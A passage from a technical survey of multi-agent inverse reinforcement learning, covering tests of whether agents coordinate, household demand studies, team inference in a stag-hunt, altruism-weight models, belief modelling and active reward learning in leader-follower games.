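The methods described so far require a formula for the agents' rewards. Revealed-preference tests instead check whether any rewards of a very general kind could explain the agents' choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that multi-agent IRL usually assumes coordination, whereas the revealed-preference approach tests for it before reconstructing any agent's utility.

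Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, develop such a test for drones that a radar is tracking. At time $t$ the radar sends a signal $p_t$, and drone $i$ responds with manoeuvres $x_t^i$. Both are lists of non-negative numbers. The drones have their own flying objectives but also want to stay hard to track as a group. Under standard tracking models, a limit on how precisely the radar can measure them, on average, becomes a limit on their combined manoeuvres. Snow and Krishnamurthy call the $M$ drones coordinated if their responses solve

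$$\max_{x^1,\dots,x^M} \; \sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i\, U^i(x^i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_t \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{M} x^i \le 1 ,$$

where each $c_i$ is a positive weight. The signal plays the part of a list of prices, and the drones share one budget. Each utility $U^i$ must be continuous, concave (so that additional amounts bring no increasing gains) and increasing, and it must depend only on drone $i$'s own manoeuvres.

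The solution is Pareto-efficient. Pareto efficiency is a weaker requirement than a shared reward, because the drones may have entirely different rewards as long as they don't waste the budget. Either a planner with a weighted team reward or bargaining among the drones can produce such a solution.

To test for coordination, the analyst looks for positive numbers $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i$ such that

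$$u_s^i - u_t^i \;\le\; \lambda_t^i\; p_t \cdot (x_s^i - x_t^i) \quad \text{for all times } s, t \text{ and every agent } i .$$

Here $u_t^i$ stands for the utility that agent $i$ gets at time $t$, and $\lambda_t^i$ for how much utility it would gain from slightly more budget. The inequality follows from concavity. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and at the best choice the tangent's slope is proportional to the prices. Everything is linear in the unknown numbers, so a linear program can quickly find them or show that none exist. If they exist, they also supply a utility function for each agent:

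$$U^i(x) = \min_t \big[\, u_t^i + \lambda_t^i\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t^i) \,\big].$$

These utilities are not unique, and different solutions of the same program can give different ones.

Sydney Afriat published the theorem for one agent in 1967, showing that a consumer's purchases are consistent with maximising some utility within a budget exactly when such numbers exist. They don't exist if, for example, the consumer buys basket X when basket Y costs no more, and later buys Y when X is cheaper.

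### What the inequalities leave out

No inequality in the program involves more than one agent. The program therefore runs Afriat's test on each agent separately, using whatever that agent happened to spend. An example that is not in the paper shows what this misses. Two housemates buy bread and cheese in two different weeks, and the price of cheese doubles in the second:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
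| Price of a loaf | 1 | 1 |
| Price of a cheese | 1 | 2 |
| Ana buys | 1 loaf, 1 cheese | 1 loaf, 2 cheeses |
| Ben buys | 2 loaves, 1 cheese | 1 loaf, 1 cheese |
| Total cost of week 1's purchases | 5 | 7 |
| Total cost of week 2's purchases | 5 | 8 |

Ana's purchases are consistent because she gets more when she spends more. Ben's are also consistent because he gets less when he can no longer afford his first basket. Both pass Afriat's test, so the pair passes the group test.

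But no planner with a fixed team reward could have made these choices. In week 1, both sets of purchases cost 5, so the planner must value the first set at least as highly as the second. In week 2, the first set would have left 1 unspent, so the planner must value the second set more highly than the first.

Snow and Krishnamurthy state their theorem for fixed weights, but the inequalities test only for efficiency with weights that may change at every step. The earlier version of the test in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2022) uses changing weights explicitly. An analyst who wants to test for fixed weights can require all agents to have the same $\lambda_t$ at each time:

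$$u_s^i - u_t^i \;\le\; \lambda_t\; p_t \cdot (x_s^i - x_t^i).$$

Each $u_t^i$ now includes its agent's weight, so the weights don't appear separately. The program is still linear. For the housemates, adding Ana's two inequalities gives $\lambda_1 \ge 2\lambda_2$ and adding Ben's gives $\lambda_1 \le \lambda_2$. No positive numbers satisfy both, so the pair correctly fails the test.

Even agents that pass the stricter test may not have a planner. Suppose two phone companies buy radio spectrum at a market price, and each maximises its own profit, which depends only on its own spectrum. The market price leads both to value an extra unit of spending equally, so they pass the test without ever communicating.

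The test can also be too easy to pass. With only one observation, the agents always pass if they use their whole budget. The same is true of any number of observations if all prices rise and fall in proportion, because any division of the budget is then consistent with agents that simply want to spend as much as possible. The radar therefore has to vary its signal in ways that change the relative prices of different manoeuvres.

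The test doesn't apply to the two boats because it assumes that agents affect each other only through the shared budget, whereas each boat's earnings depend directly on the other's hours. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* also describes a test for agents in a Nash equilibrium of a potential game. If a group passes both tests, we can't tell from the records whether the agents are coordinating or each pursuing its own reward.

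### The detector for noisy records

With noisy measurements, even a perfectly coordinated group will usually fail the exact test. Snow and Krishnamurthy therefore measure how badly it fails. If the radar records $\hat x_t^i = x_t^i + \varepsilon_t^i$, they find the smallest $\Phi$ for which

$$u_s^i - u_t^i \;\le\; \lambda_t^i \big[\, p_t \cdot (\hat x_s^i - \hat x_t^i) + \Phi \,\big]$$

has a solution for every agent. They compare it with the largest violation that noise alone could produce,

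$$\Psi = \max_{i,\; s \ne t}\; p_t \cdot (\varepsilon_t^i - \varepsilon_s^i).$$

For a coordinated group, $\Phi$ cannot exceed $\Psi$, because the true utilities satisfy the exact inequalities and the errors shift each inequality by at most $\lambda_t^i \Psi$. The analyst doesn't know the errors but can simulate them many times and calculate how often $\Psi$ exceeds the measured $\Phi$. If it does so in less than, say, 5% of the simulations, the analyst rejects coordination.

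This procedure rejects a coordinated group at most 5% of the time if the analyst's noise model is correct. It has no similar guarantee against accepting an uncoordinated group, which is the more serious mistake for someone about to fit a single planner.

The simulations used three drones, each choosing two numbers, and ten radar signals. In 300 runs at each noise level, the share of simulated errors that exceeded $\Phi$ stayed at 1 for coordinated drones. For uncoordinated drones, the share was lower but rose with the noise, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting the threshold close to 1 when the noise is small.

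But the uncoordinated drones chose their manoeuvres at random. The results therefore show that the detector can distinguish purposeful from random behaviour, but not that it can distinguish a team from three self-interested drones. If each drone had its own budget and spent it as well as possible, all three would satisfy the inequalities.

Two of the three utilities in the simulation aren't concave. One is the product of the drone's two numbers, which quadruples when both double. A planner maximising the sum of these utilities would give the whole budget to a single drone each time. The drones would still pass, because the program doesn't test how they divided the budget.

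Snow and Krishnamurthy also propose a reconstruction method that guards against the worst errors in the records. They measure its error as the distance between the efficient choices under the inferred utilities and the true ones. With a noise variance of 1, the method reduced the average error from 6.03 to 5.10 and the worst-case error from 6.53 to 5.72. The method helps when the agents are coordinated, but it doesn't test whether they are.

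### Couples as one decision-maker

Economists have tested the single-planner assumption most directly on households. They had long applied the theory of individual demand to families, as if each were one person. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, asked what changes if a household has two members with different preferences who always reach efficient decisions.

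A single decision-maker's purchases satisfy a testable symmetry. If we compensate the buyer for lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of bread changes cheese purchases by as much as the same rise in the price of cheese changes bread purchases. The boats on the river violated a similar condition, since a change in boat A's cost affected boat B's hours but a change in boat B's cost did not affect boat A's hours.

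An efficient couple can violate this symmetry, but only in a particular way. The couple maximises a weighted sum of two utilities, and prices can affect the weights. A price change then has the usual symmetric effect and also shifts some influence from one partner to the other. Such a shift always changes purchases in the same proportions, towards what one partner wants and away from what the other wants. The table of price responses therefore has the form

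$$S = \Sigma + a\, b^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma$ is symmetric, $a$ lists how purchases of each good respond to the partners' relative weight, and $b$ how the price of each good affects that weight. With enough goods, most asymmetric tables don't have this form, so an analyst can test for efficiency as well.

Browning and Chiappori applied both tests to Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected ordinary symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they could not reject the weaker conditions for an efficient couple. An unsuitable demand formula probably did not cause the rejection for couples, because it should have caused one for people living alone too. The couples' spending was therefore consistent with efficiency, but not with maximising one fixed team reward.

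Another test is whether a household's spending depends on which partner receives the income. A planner with fixed weights cares only about the household's total income, so moving income from one partner to the other shouldn't change what they buy. Ordinary income data are a poor test, since couples in which the wife earns more may differ in many other ways. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) instead uses a change in British policy in the late 1970s that transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. Using the Family Expenditure Survey, it finds that families spent more on women's and children's clothing, relative to men's, after the change.

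The timing fits the idea that the wives' preferences gained weight, but something else could have changed at the same time, so an analyst needs a comparison group that the policy didn't affect, such as childless couples. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources? Further Evidence*, Hotchkiss (2005) replicated the shift towards women's clothing but found it among childless couples too. Later research found no similar shift among childless married couples and again rejected pooling, so the evidence is still fairly strong.

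If spending does depend on who receives the money, the couple doesn't have one fixed team reward, but it may still be efficient. A team reward fitted to past purchases with IRL would wrongly predict that a new policy moving money from one partner to the other has no effect on spending.

### Working out who is on the team

A test of the whole group can fail because only some of its members are working together, as when four of the ten firms in a market run a cartel. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) infer from behaviour which agents form a team.

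Their method builds models of the group from two kinds of planning. In joint planning, a team follows the single-planner assumption. In a best response, an agent maximises its own reward and treats the others' behaviour as part of the environment. The two can be combined, so that A and B plan jointly while C responds to them for its own benefit. Each combination is a hypothesis $h$ about the group, and the observer updates its probability by Bayes' rule:

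$$P(h \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(h) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, h), \qquad P(a \mid s, h) \propto e^{\beta Q_h(s,a)} .$$

Here $Q_h$ is the value of an action under the hypothesis, and $\beta$ has the same role as in Malik and colleagues' model of a person who makes mistakes.

Shum and colleagues tried this on a stag hunt played on a grid, with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. At least two hunters must reach a stag at the same moment to catch it, and they split its 20 points.

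Suppose a hunter stands next to a hare but steps towards a stag. To a hunter working alone, the hare is worth 1 and the stag is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$ and only these two options, a lone hunter would choose the stag about 27% of the time, while a hunter with a partner nearby would almost always choose it. This step multiplies the odds of the team hypothesis over the alternative by nearly four.

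The researchers showed nine such scenes to 37 people, who rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model's estimates closely matched the average ratings, often after a single move. In one scene, B and C seem to be cornering a stag until C turns aside for a hare, and both the people's ratings and the model's estimates for that pair quickly dropped. The model also predicted people's guesses about the hunters' next moves better than a model without joint planning.

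These results show that the method's judgments are much like people's, but not that they are accurate about real teams. The method also requires the rewards to be known. An observer who didn't know what a hare is worth to a hunter couldn't tell whether a hunter who ignores one is on a team or just doesn't like hares. This is the same problem as with the weight and the cost in the bay, and solving it takes observations from other settings, such as one with a hare and no other hunters.

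The number of ways to divide agents into teams also grows quickly, from 5 for three agents to 115,975 for ten. Shum and colleagues suggest using visible signs of group membership to narrow the search, but warn that these signs could introduce biases.

### Checks to run, in order

The first three checks need only existing records. The others need a change in the agents' situation, which the analyst can make or find in the records.

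1. **Team membership.** Fit a planner to the whole group, then fit models in which one or more agents act for themselves, and compare their predictions on new records. The assumption fails if leaving an agent out of the team clearly improves the predictions.
2. **Consistent choices.** Look for cases in which the group chose plan X when Y was available, and later chose Y when X was available and cheaper. After allowing for noise, such a case rules out a fixed team reward. If each agent's own choices are still consistent, the agents may be bargaining with changing weights or acting independently.
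3. **Correlated deviations.** Compare the correlation between the agents' deviations with what joint control predicts. A mismatch counts against a planner who sets everyone's actions during the task, but not against a plan made beforehand.
4. **A second setting.** Fit the planner model in one setting and predict behaviour in another. If the model predicts 2 hours of fishing and the boats fish for 1.67, either the planner assumption is wrong or the model of costs is.
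5. **A change in how the agents affect each other.** Find a case where one agent's actions began to help or harm the others more, or less, than before. Agents without a planner will typically respond too little, like the boats that fished for 3.6 hours instead of 4.5.
6. **Effects in both directions.** Change A's costs slightly and see how B responds, then do the reverse. If only one of them responds to the other's costs, no single planner is choosing for both. Equal responses don't rule out self-interest, since self-interested boats in the same bay also respond equally.
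7. **A transfer between agents.** Move money or other resources from one agent to another without changing the total. If the group's behaviour depends on who holds the resources, its team reward isn't fixed. This check only works if the agents can pass the resources on freely, because a planner can't spend one robot's battery charge on another robot.

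## Fitting models that do not assume a shared reward

If these checks count against a single planner, the analyst can infer a separate reward for each agent. This requires another assumption about how the agents' choices depend on one another. The simplest is that each agent responds as well as it can to what the others actually do.

### One linear program per agent

Reddy and colleagues (2012) make this assumption in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*. It means that the agents play a Nash equilibrium. If the analyst holds everyone else's observed policy fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Let $P_*$ contain the transition probabilities under the observed joint policy, and $P^i_a$ those that result if agent $i$ takes action $a$ while the others carry on as before. For a reward that depends only on the state, Ng and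 Russell's condition becomes

$$(P_* - P^i_a)\,(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1}\, r^i \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ of agent } i .$$

The condition is linear in the agent's own reward and does not include the other agents' rewards, so the analyst can solve one linear program per agent. Natarajan and colleagues also had separate programs, but each covered only the traffic at one signal. Here the matrices cover the full state, so each agent's program reflects how the others behave.

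The conditions are weak, however, as they were for the two hunters who both hunt stag. If two players both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, their programs contain only two inequalities for eight payoffs. Both inequalities are true, unlike the planner's, but they don't determine whether the players would be better off if both cooperated.

Lin and colleagues' grid games are not a fair test of this method, because their players were cooperating instead of playing an equilibrium.

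### Two walkers with different rewards

The separate-control model of Muench and colleagues also gives each agent its own reward, but it allows for mistakes.

To fit the model, the researchers approximate each reward by a quadratic function around the recorded paths. They then work backwards from the last step, solving for both walkers' average actions together at each step because each depends on the other. They adjust the reward weights until the recorded steps are as probable as possible.

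They tested this on 2,000 simulated runs of the two walkers with different rewards. The obstacle model had returned weights that were too low for these walkers, but the separate-control model recovered all six weights to the precision reported.

The test was easy because the same model generated the data and the true rewards were quadratic, which makes the approximation exact. At a simulated zebra crossing, where the car's reward was not quadratic, the method sometimes settled on slightly wrong paths and predicted too little variation in the car's movements. In a maximum entropy model, variation sets the scale of the reward, so this error could make the inferred weights too small. The method also requires the analyst to know how actions change the state.

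In the same simulation, Muench and colleagues gave one pedestrian a share in the car's reward for making progress. This pedestrian hurried at the start of the crossing to make room. The researchers set this share by hand, but an analyst watching real pedestrians would have to estimate it.

### Inferring how much agents care about each other

Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate each agent's concern for the others together with its own reward. Agent $i$ has an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which covers only what it wants for itself, and an altruism weight $\lambda_i$. In a group of $n$ agents it maximises

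$$R_i(s,\mathbf a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne i} r_k(s,a_k) .$$

If $\lambda_i = 0$, the agent is self-interested. If every agent's weight is $n-1$, they all maximise the sum of the intrinsic rewards, which is a team reward. The analyst can therefore estimate where each agent falls between selfish and team behaviour instead of assuming one or the other. The model also allows negative weights for hostile agents, and weights above $n-1$ for agents who put others ahead of themselves.

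The team end of the scale still doesn't have a planner. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent responds to the others' policies with occasional mistakes:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta \bar Q_i(s,a)} .$$

Here $\bar Q_i$ averages over the others' actions, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Two hunters who share their catch can still both hunt hare in such an equilibrium.

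Each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so an agent can help or harm another only by changing later states. To model the two boats this way, the analyst would have to include the remaining fish in the state, so that one boat's fishing lowers the other's later catch.

### Telling altruism from personal taste

Suppose chef A keeps passing tomatoes to chef B, who enjoys cooking. A may simply like passing tomatoes, or may want B to enjoy the work. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium condition shows why recordings of this pair may not settle the matter:

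$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_i(a \mid s) = r_i(s,a) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\bar r_k(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s') \mid s,a\big] - V_i(s),$$

where $\bar r_k$ is agent $k$'s average intrinsic reward in state $s$, and $V_i$ the value of continuing. The recordings reveal the left side if the analyst knows $\beta$, but every reward and value on the right is unknown. Even if the analyst also knows $\lambda_i$, many intrinsic rewards fit, just as reward shaping leaves many rewards possible for a single agent.

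Changing A's partner provides more information, because A's intrinsic reward and altruism weight stay the same while the partner's behaviour and wishes change. Suppose A now works with C, who likes delivering soup but not cooking it. If A still passes tomatoes, A probably likes passing them. If A clears C's path to the counter instead, A probably cares about its partner.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that with $n+1$ agents, each observed in two groups, the altruism weights are exactly identifiable and the intrinsic rewards are identifiable up to a constant. For two-player games, this means observing three agents in all three pairs. The proof requires a known $\beta$ and partners who differ enough in how they affect what happens next. The researchers acknowledge that this last condition is hard to check in practice.

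The result also relies on an agent's altruism weight being the same towards everyone. If A likes B and dislikes C, changing A's partner also changes A's altruism weight. The agents must also know each other's intrinsic rewards, which is more plausible for colleagues than for strangers.

### Two ways to estimate the weights

One of Villin and Dimitrakakis's two Bayesian methods guesses the rewards and altruism weights, computes the equilibrium, and calculates how probable the recordings are under it. A given reward can have several quantal response equilibria, although they describe the equilibrium as unique. For example, if two drivers each earn 1 for keeping to the same side and $\beta = 4$, it is an equilibrium for both to keep left 98% of the time, for both to keep right 98% of the time, or for both to choose a side at random. A method that computes only one of these could reject the true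 reward because the drivers settled on another.

Their preferred method does not have to compute an equilibrium. It first estimates policies from the recordings, then scores each candidate reward by how close those policies are to the agents' noisy best responses to each other. In their largest random games, it took 384 seconds on average, compared with 6,200 for the other method.

Those games had three players, 512 states and five actions. The researchers provided 200 recordings, either all from one group of three agents or divided among the four such groups that four agents can form. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the preferred method's error in the altruism weights was 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with four. Its error in the intrinsic rewards fell by a factor of about seven. Two existing methods, which used one group, had altruism errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

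The slower method did well (0.059) even with one group, which in theory should not be enough. The prior and the limits on the rewards may have helped. Every true intrinsic reward was either 0 or 1, and the method considered only rewards between those values, which excludes many of the alternatives that shaping would otherwise allow. In tests with weaker priors, the intrinsic estimates became no better than guesses when the prior was nearly uniform.

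In the kitchen experiment with three chefs, the error in the intrinsic rewards also fell, from 0.225 with one pair to 0.016 with all three. The altruism error was 0.008, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26 if random guessing means picking any weight from −5 to 5. The chefs' true weights all lay between −0.25 and 0, so the estimates could hardly tell an indifferent chef from a hostile one. The artificial partner worked well because the method had learned the chefs' intrinsic rewards.

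### When agents may be wrong about each other

In an equilibrium, every agent correctly anticipates how the others tend to behave. People who have just met often don't. Suppose a hunter can catch a hare worth 1 alone, or a stag worth $v$ if the other hunter joins in. A hunter who expects the other to choose stag with probability $q$ will choose hare if

$$q\,v < 1 .$$

If a hunter chooses hare when the other hunter chooses stag 80% of the time, an analyst who assumes the first hunter's expectations are correct concludes that the stag's value, $v$, is below 1.25. But the first hunter may value the stag at 2 and wrongly expect help only 40% of the time. The choice of hare constrains the product of the stag's value and the expected probability of help, not either one separately.

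Wu and colleagues model these beliefs explicitly, drawing on theory of mind, the ability to explain others' behaviour by what they want and believe. The analyst lists reward functions, called profiles, that a teammate might have. As the recording proceeds, the method updates the probability of each profile by Bayes' rule, as Shum and colleagues do for possible teams, to estimate what each person could have believed about the other at each moment. It then runs maximum entropy IRL on one agent at a time, simulating the teammate according to those changing beliefs.

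The researchers tested the method on a simulated rescue by a medic and an explorer, using 16 recordings of 25 steps. Both agents had to be at a victim's location to evacuate the victim, and the medic could call for help. The table compares some of the true reward weights with the inferred ones. In one condition, the method was given the teammate's true reward. In the others, it had to choose among three profiles.

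| Agent and feature | True weight | Teammate's reward known | Profiles include the true reward | Profiles omit the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: answering calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The medic appears to value waiting about as much as evacuating people. Wrong beliefs can't be the main cause, because the same thing happens when the method is given the explorer's reward. A more likely cause is that the medic often has to wait for the explorer before they can evacuate anyone. The method assigns reward to the waiting itself, although waiting was useful only because it led to an evacuation.

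The inferred rewards still reproduced the behaviour fairly well. When the profiles omitted the true reward, the explorer's feature counts differed from the recordings by a total of 1.26, compared with 2.25 when the researchers reran the simulation with the true rewards. For the medic, the totals were 4.50 and 2.38. An analyst could use such a reward to predict this team's behaviour, but the weights may not reflect the agents' priorities.

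The weights failed to converge when the method always assumed that the teammate wanted the opposite of its true goals. This failure did not occur when the list also included the true profile and a random one, because the recordings quickly made the opposite profile improbable. The risk is therefore greatest when no profile on the list is close to the truth.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

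Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, set up a more general model of beliefs. Each agent's reward depends on the state it reaches, through features $\Phi$ that all the agents share and weights $w_i$ that belong to agent $i$. The method estimates the discounted features that the agent can expect after its own action, averaged over what it believes the others will do:

$$\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s, a_i, \text{beliefs}\Big], \qquad \bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)\cdot w_i .$$

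If each agent's beliefs match the others' actual policies, this gives a quantal response equilibrium. Other beliefs give a model of limited reasoning, in which each agent expects the others to think one fewer step ahead than it does. The analyst can switch between these assumptions without changing the form of the reward.

The method fits the model by adjusting $\bar\Psi_i$ and $w_i$ until the recorded actions score higher than sampled alternatives. It also requires the expected features at one step to agree with the features reached next plus the discounted features expected from there. Both parts use only the recordings, so the analyst doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or run a simulator. This makes the method practical for animals, whose surroundings and movements are hard to simulate.

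However, the method assumes that each agent expected the others to behave as they did on average in the recordings. In practice, it would therefore misjudge the mistaken hunter just as an equilibrium model does. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring the agents' actual beliefs to future work.

This can matter in one of their simulated games, where two players can each collect their own gems, worth 1, or jointly collect a gem worth 6. Half the recordings came from fully cooperative players and half from fully competitive ones, so an average over both kinds of partner may not match what any player believes in a particular game. The learned players nevertheless earned 2.95 each with discrete actions, compared with 3.58 for the demonstrators and 2.59 for the better of two existing methods.

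When the agents could move any distance in any direction, the correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.83 in a game where two agents cover two landmarks. In a game where one agent tries to keep another from its target, the correlation was 0.72 for the agent approaching the target and 0.34 for the agent blocking it. The researchers claim only to find rewards compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true ones.

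In another experiment, pairs of mice had to go to the same reward zone to be fed. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own position, while the follower's rose sharply when it was close to the leader. The difference in how they valued closeness was statistically significant, but there were only five pairs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to different motivations in the two mice, but a shared reward with divided roles could produce the same behavior. If both mice want only the food and one always picks the zone, the other does best by staying close. The model has separate terms for each mouse's position and for the distance between them, but none that gives a reward only when both are in the same zone. The follower's liking for closeness may therefore be a proxy for wanting the food, as the medic's waiting seems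 to be for the evacuation.

### Choosing what to observe next

The methods so far leave the analyst with whatever recordings exist. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, show how much this can hide and how to get more information. They study games in which a leader commits to a policy $\mu$ and a follower responds. The follower chooses action $b$ with probability

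$$\nu_\mu(b) \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_a \mu(a)\, r(a,b)\Big),$$

where $r$ is the follower's reward and a larger $\eta$ means fewer mistakes. The leader's policy $\mu$ determines which average of the rewards the analyst sees.

For example, a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a park, and a poacher chooses where to hunt. Suppose the south is worth 0 to the poacher whatever the ranger does, and $\eta = 1$. Two poachers with different rewards can behave identically under one patrol policy:

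| | Cautious poacher | Bold poacher |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the north without a patrol | 4 | 2 |
| Reward in the north with a patrol | −2 | 0 |
| Chance of hunting in the north if the ranger is there 50% of the time | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of hunting in the north if the ranger is there 80% of the time | 31% | 60% |

If the ranger always splits the time equally, no number of observations can show whether more patrols would keep this poacher away. Bergerault and colleagues prove that some games have this problem whatever fixed policy the leader uses. Even with unlimited observations, no method can guarantee the leader a better than even chance of choosing a nearly optimal policy in these games.

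The researchers solve this by varying the leader's policy. After each response, the algorithm re-estimates the follower's reward weights and picks the policy whose response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It only needs to find a reward that leads to good decisions, not the exact one. After enough preliminary observations, the leader's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of further interactions, so quadrupling $K$ halves the loss. The researchers prove that no method can achieve a better rate in the hardest games, apart from logarithmic factors.

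In simulations of an anti-poaching task, averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including choosing patrols at random and learning from a fixed equilibrium.

This approach requires the analyst to control one of the agents. Its guarantee covers only two-player games whose state does not change, and it requires the features and $\eta$ to be known. The number of preliminary observations the guarantee requires grows exponentially with how strongly the rewards can influence the follower's choices, although the algorithm can run with fewer. The poacher must also respond to each patrol without considering how that response will affect later patrols. A poacher who knew that the ranger was learning might avoid the best area for a while to mislead the ranger.

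### The cost of separate rewards

Fitting a separate reward for each agent requires estimating more weights from the same recordings. With four agents and ten features, a shared team reward has 10 weights, while separate rewards have 40 in total. Adding one altruism weight per agent raises the total to 44. If each agent instead has a different altruism weight for each of the other three, the total is 52.

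An analyst with few recordings can estimate fewer weights by giving similar agents the same ones. This assumes that those agents have similar rewards, but not that they share one. Suppose each recording gives an independent estimate of one agent's weight with a standard error of $\sigma$, and there are $m$ recordings of each of two agents. Using the average of all $2m$ estimates for both agents gives a smaller expected squared error than averaging each agent's estimates separately if their true weights differ by less than $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and 50 recordings of each agent, the true weights must differ by less than 0.2.

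Fitting separate rewards also requires a new assumption about how the agents respond to each other, and more recordings don't remove the need for it. Suppose one boat in the original bay always goes out first, and the other sees how long it fishes before deciding. If both have an hourly cost of 3, the first fishes for 4.5 hours, because it knows the second will cut back, and the second fishes for 2.25. An analyst who assumes that they choose at the same time infers a cost of 0.75 for the first boat and 3 for the second. Assuming a single planner gives −1.5 for both. Fitting separate rewards is more accurate here, but it still gets the first boat's cost badly wrong.

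### Which model to choose

| What the analyst knows | Model to fit | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One controller sees everything and sets every action | Single planner | Weights and a prior, if individual rewards matter |
| The agents share a goal but have separate views | Common reward with separate policies | A description of what each agent can see |
| Each agent pursues its own goal and knows how the others behave | Separate rewards in equilibrium | The kind of equilibrium |
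| Familiar agents may care about each other | Intrinsic rewards with altruism weights | Recordings of the agents in several groups |
| The agents are still learning about each other | Separate rewards with changing beliefs | A list of goals that a teammate might have |
| The analyst can control one of the agents | Actively chosen interactions | Permission and time to try different policies |

If the analyst has only fixed recordings and doesn't know the transition probabilities, the method of Zhang and colleagues can fit separate rewards, as long as the agents' expectations about each other were roughly correct.

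The single-planner model is still the better choice when one planner controls all the agents, as with robots under one program. Muench and colleagues recommend the joint-control model when a centralised controller sets the actions, because their separate-control model roughly halved the weights of jointly controlled walkers.

The single-planner model can also be the better choice when the agents have passed the tests for coordination and the analyst needs only the team's total reward. For example, an engineer replacing the software that runs a warehouse needs to know what the whole fleet was maximising. Fitting a separate reward for each agent would add parameters that the engineer doesn't need.
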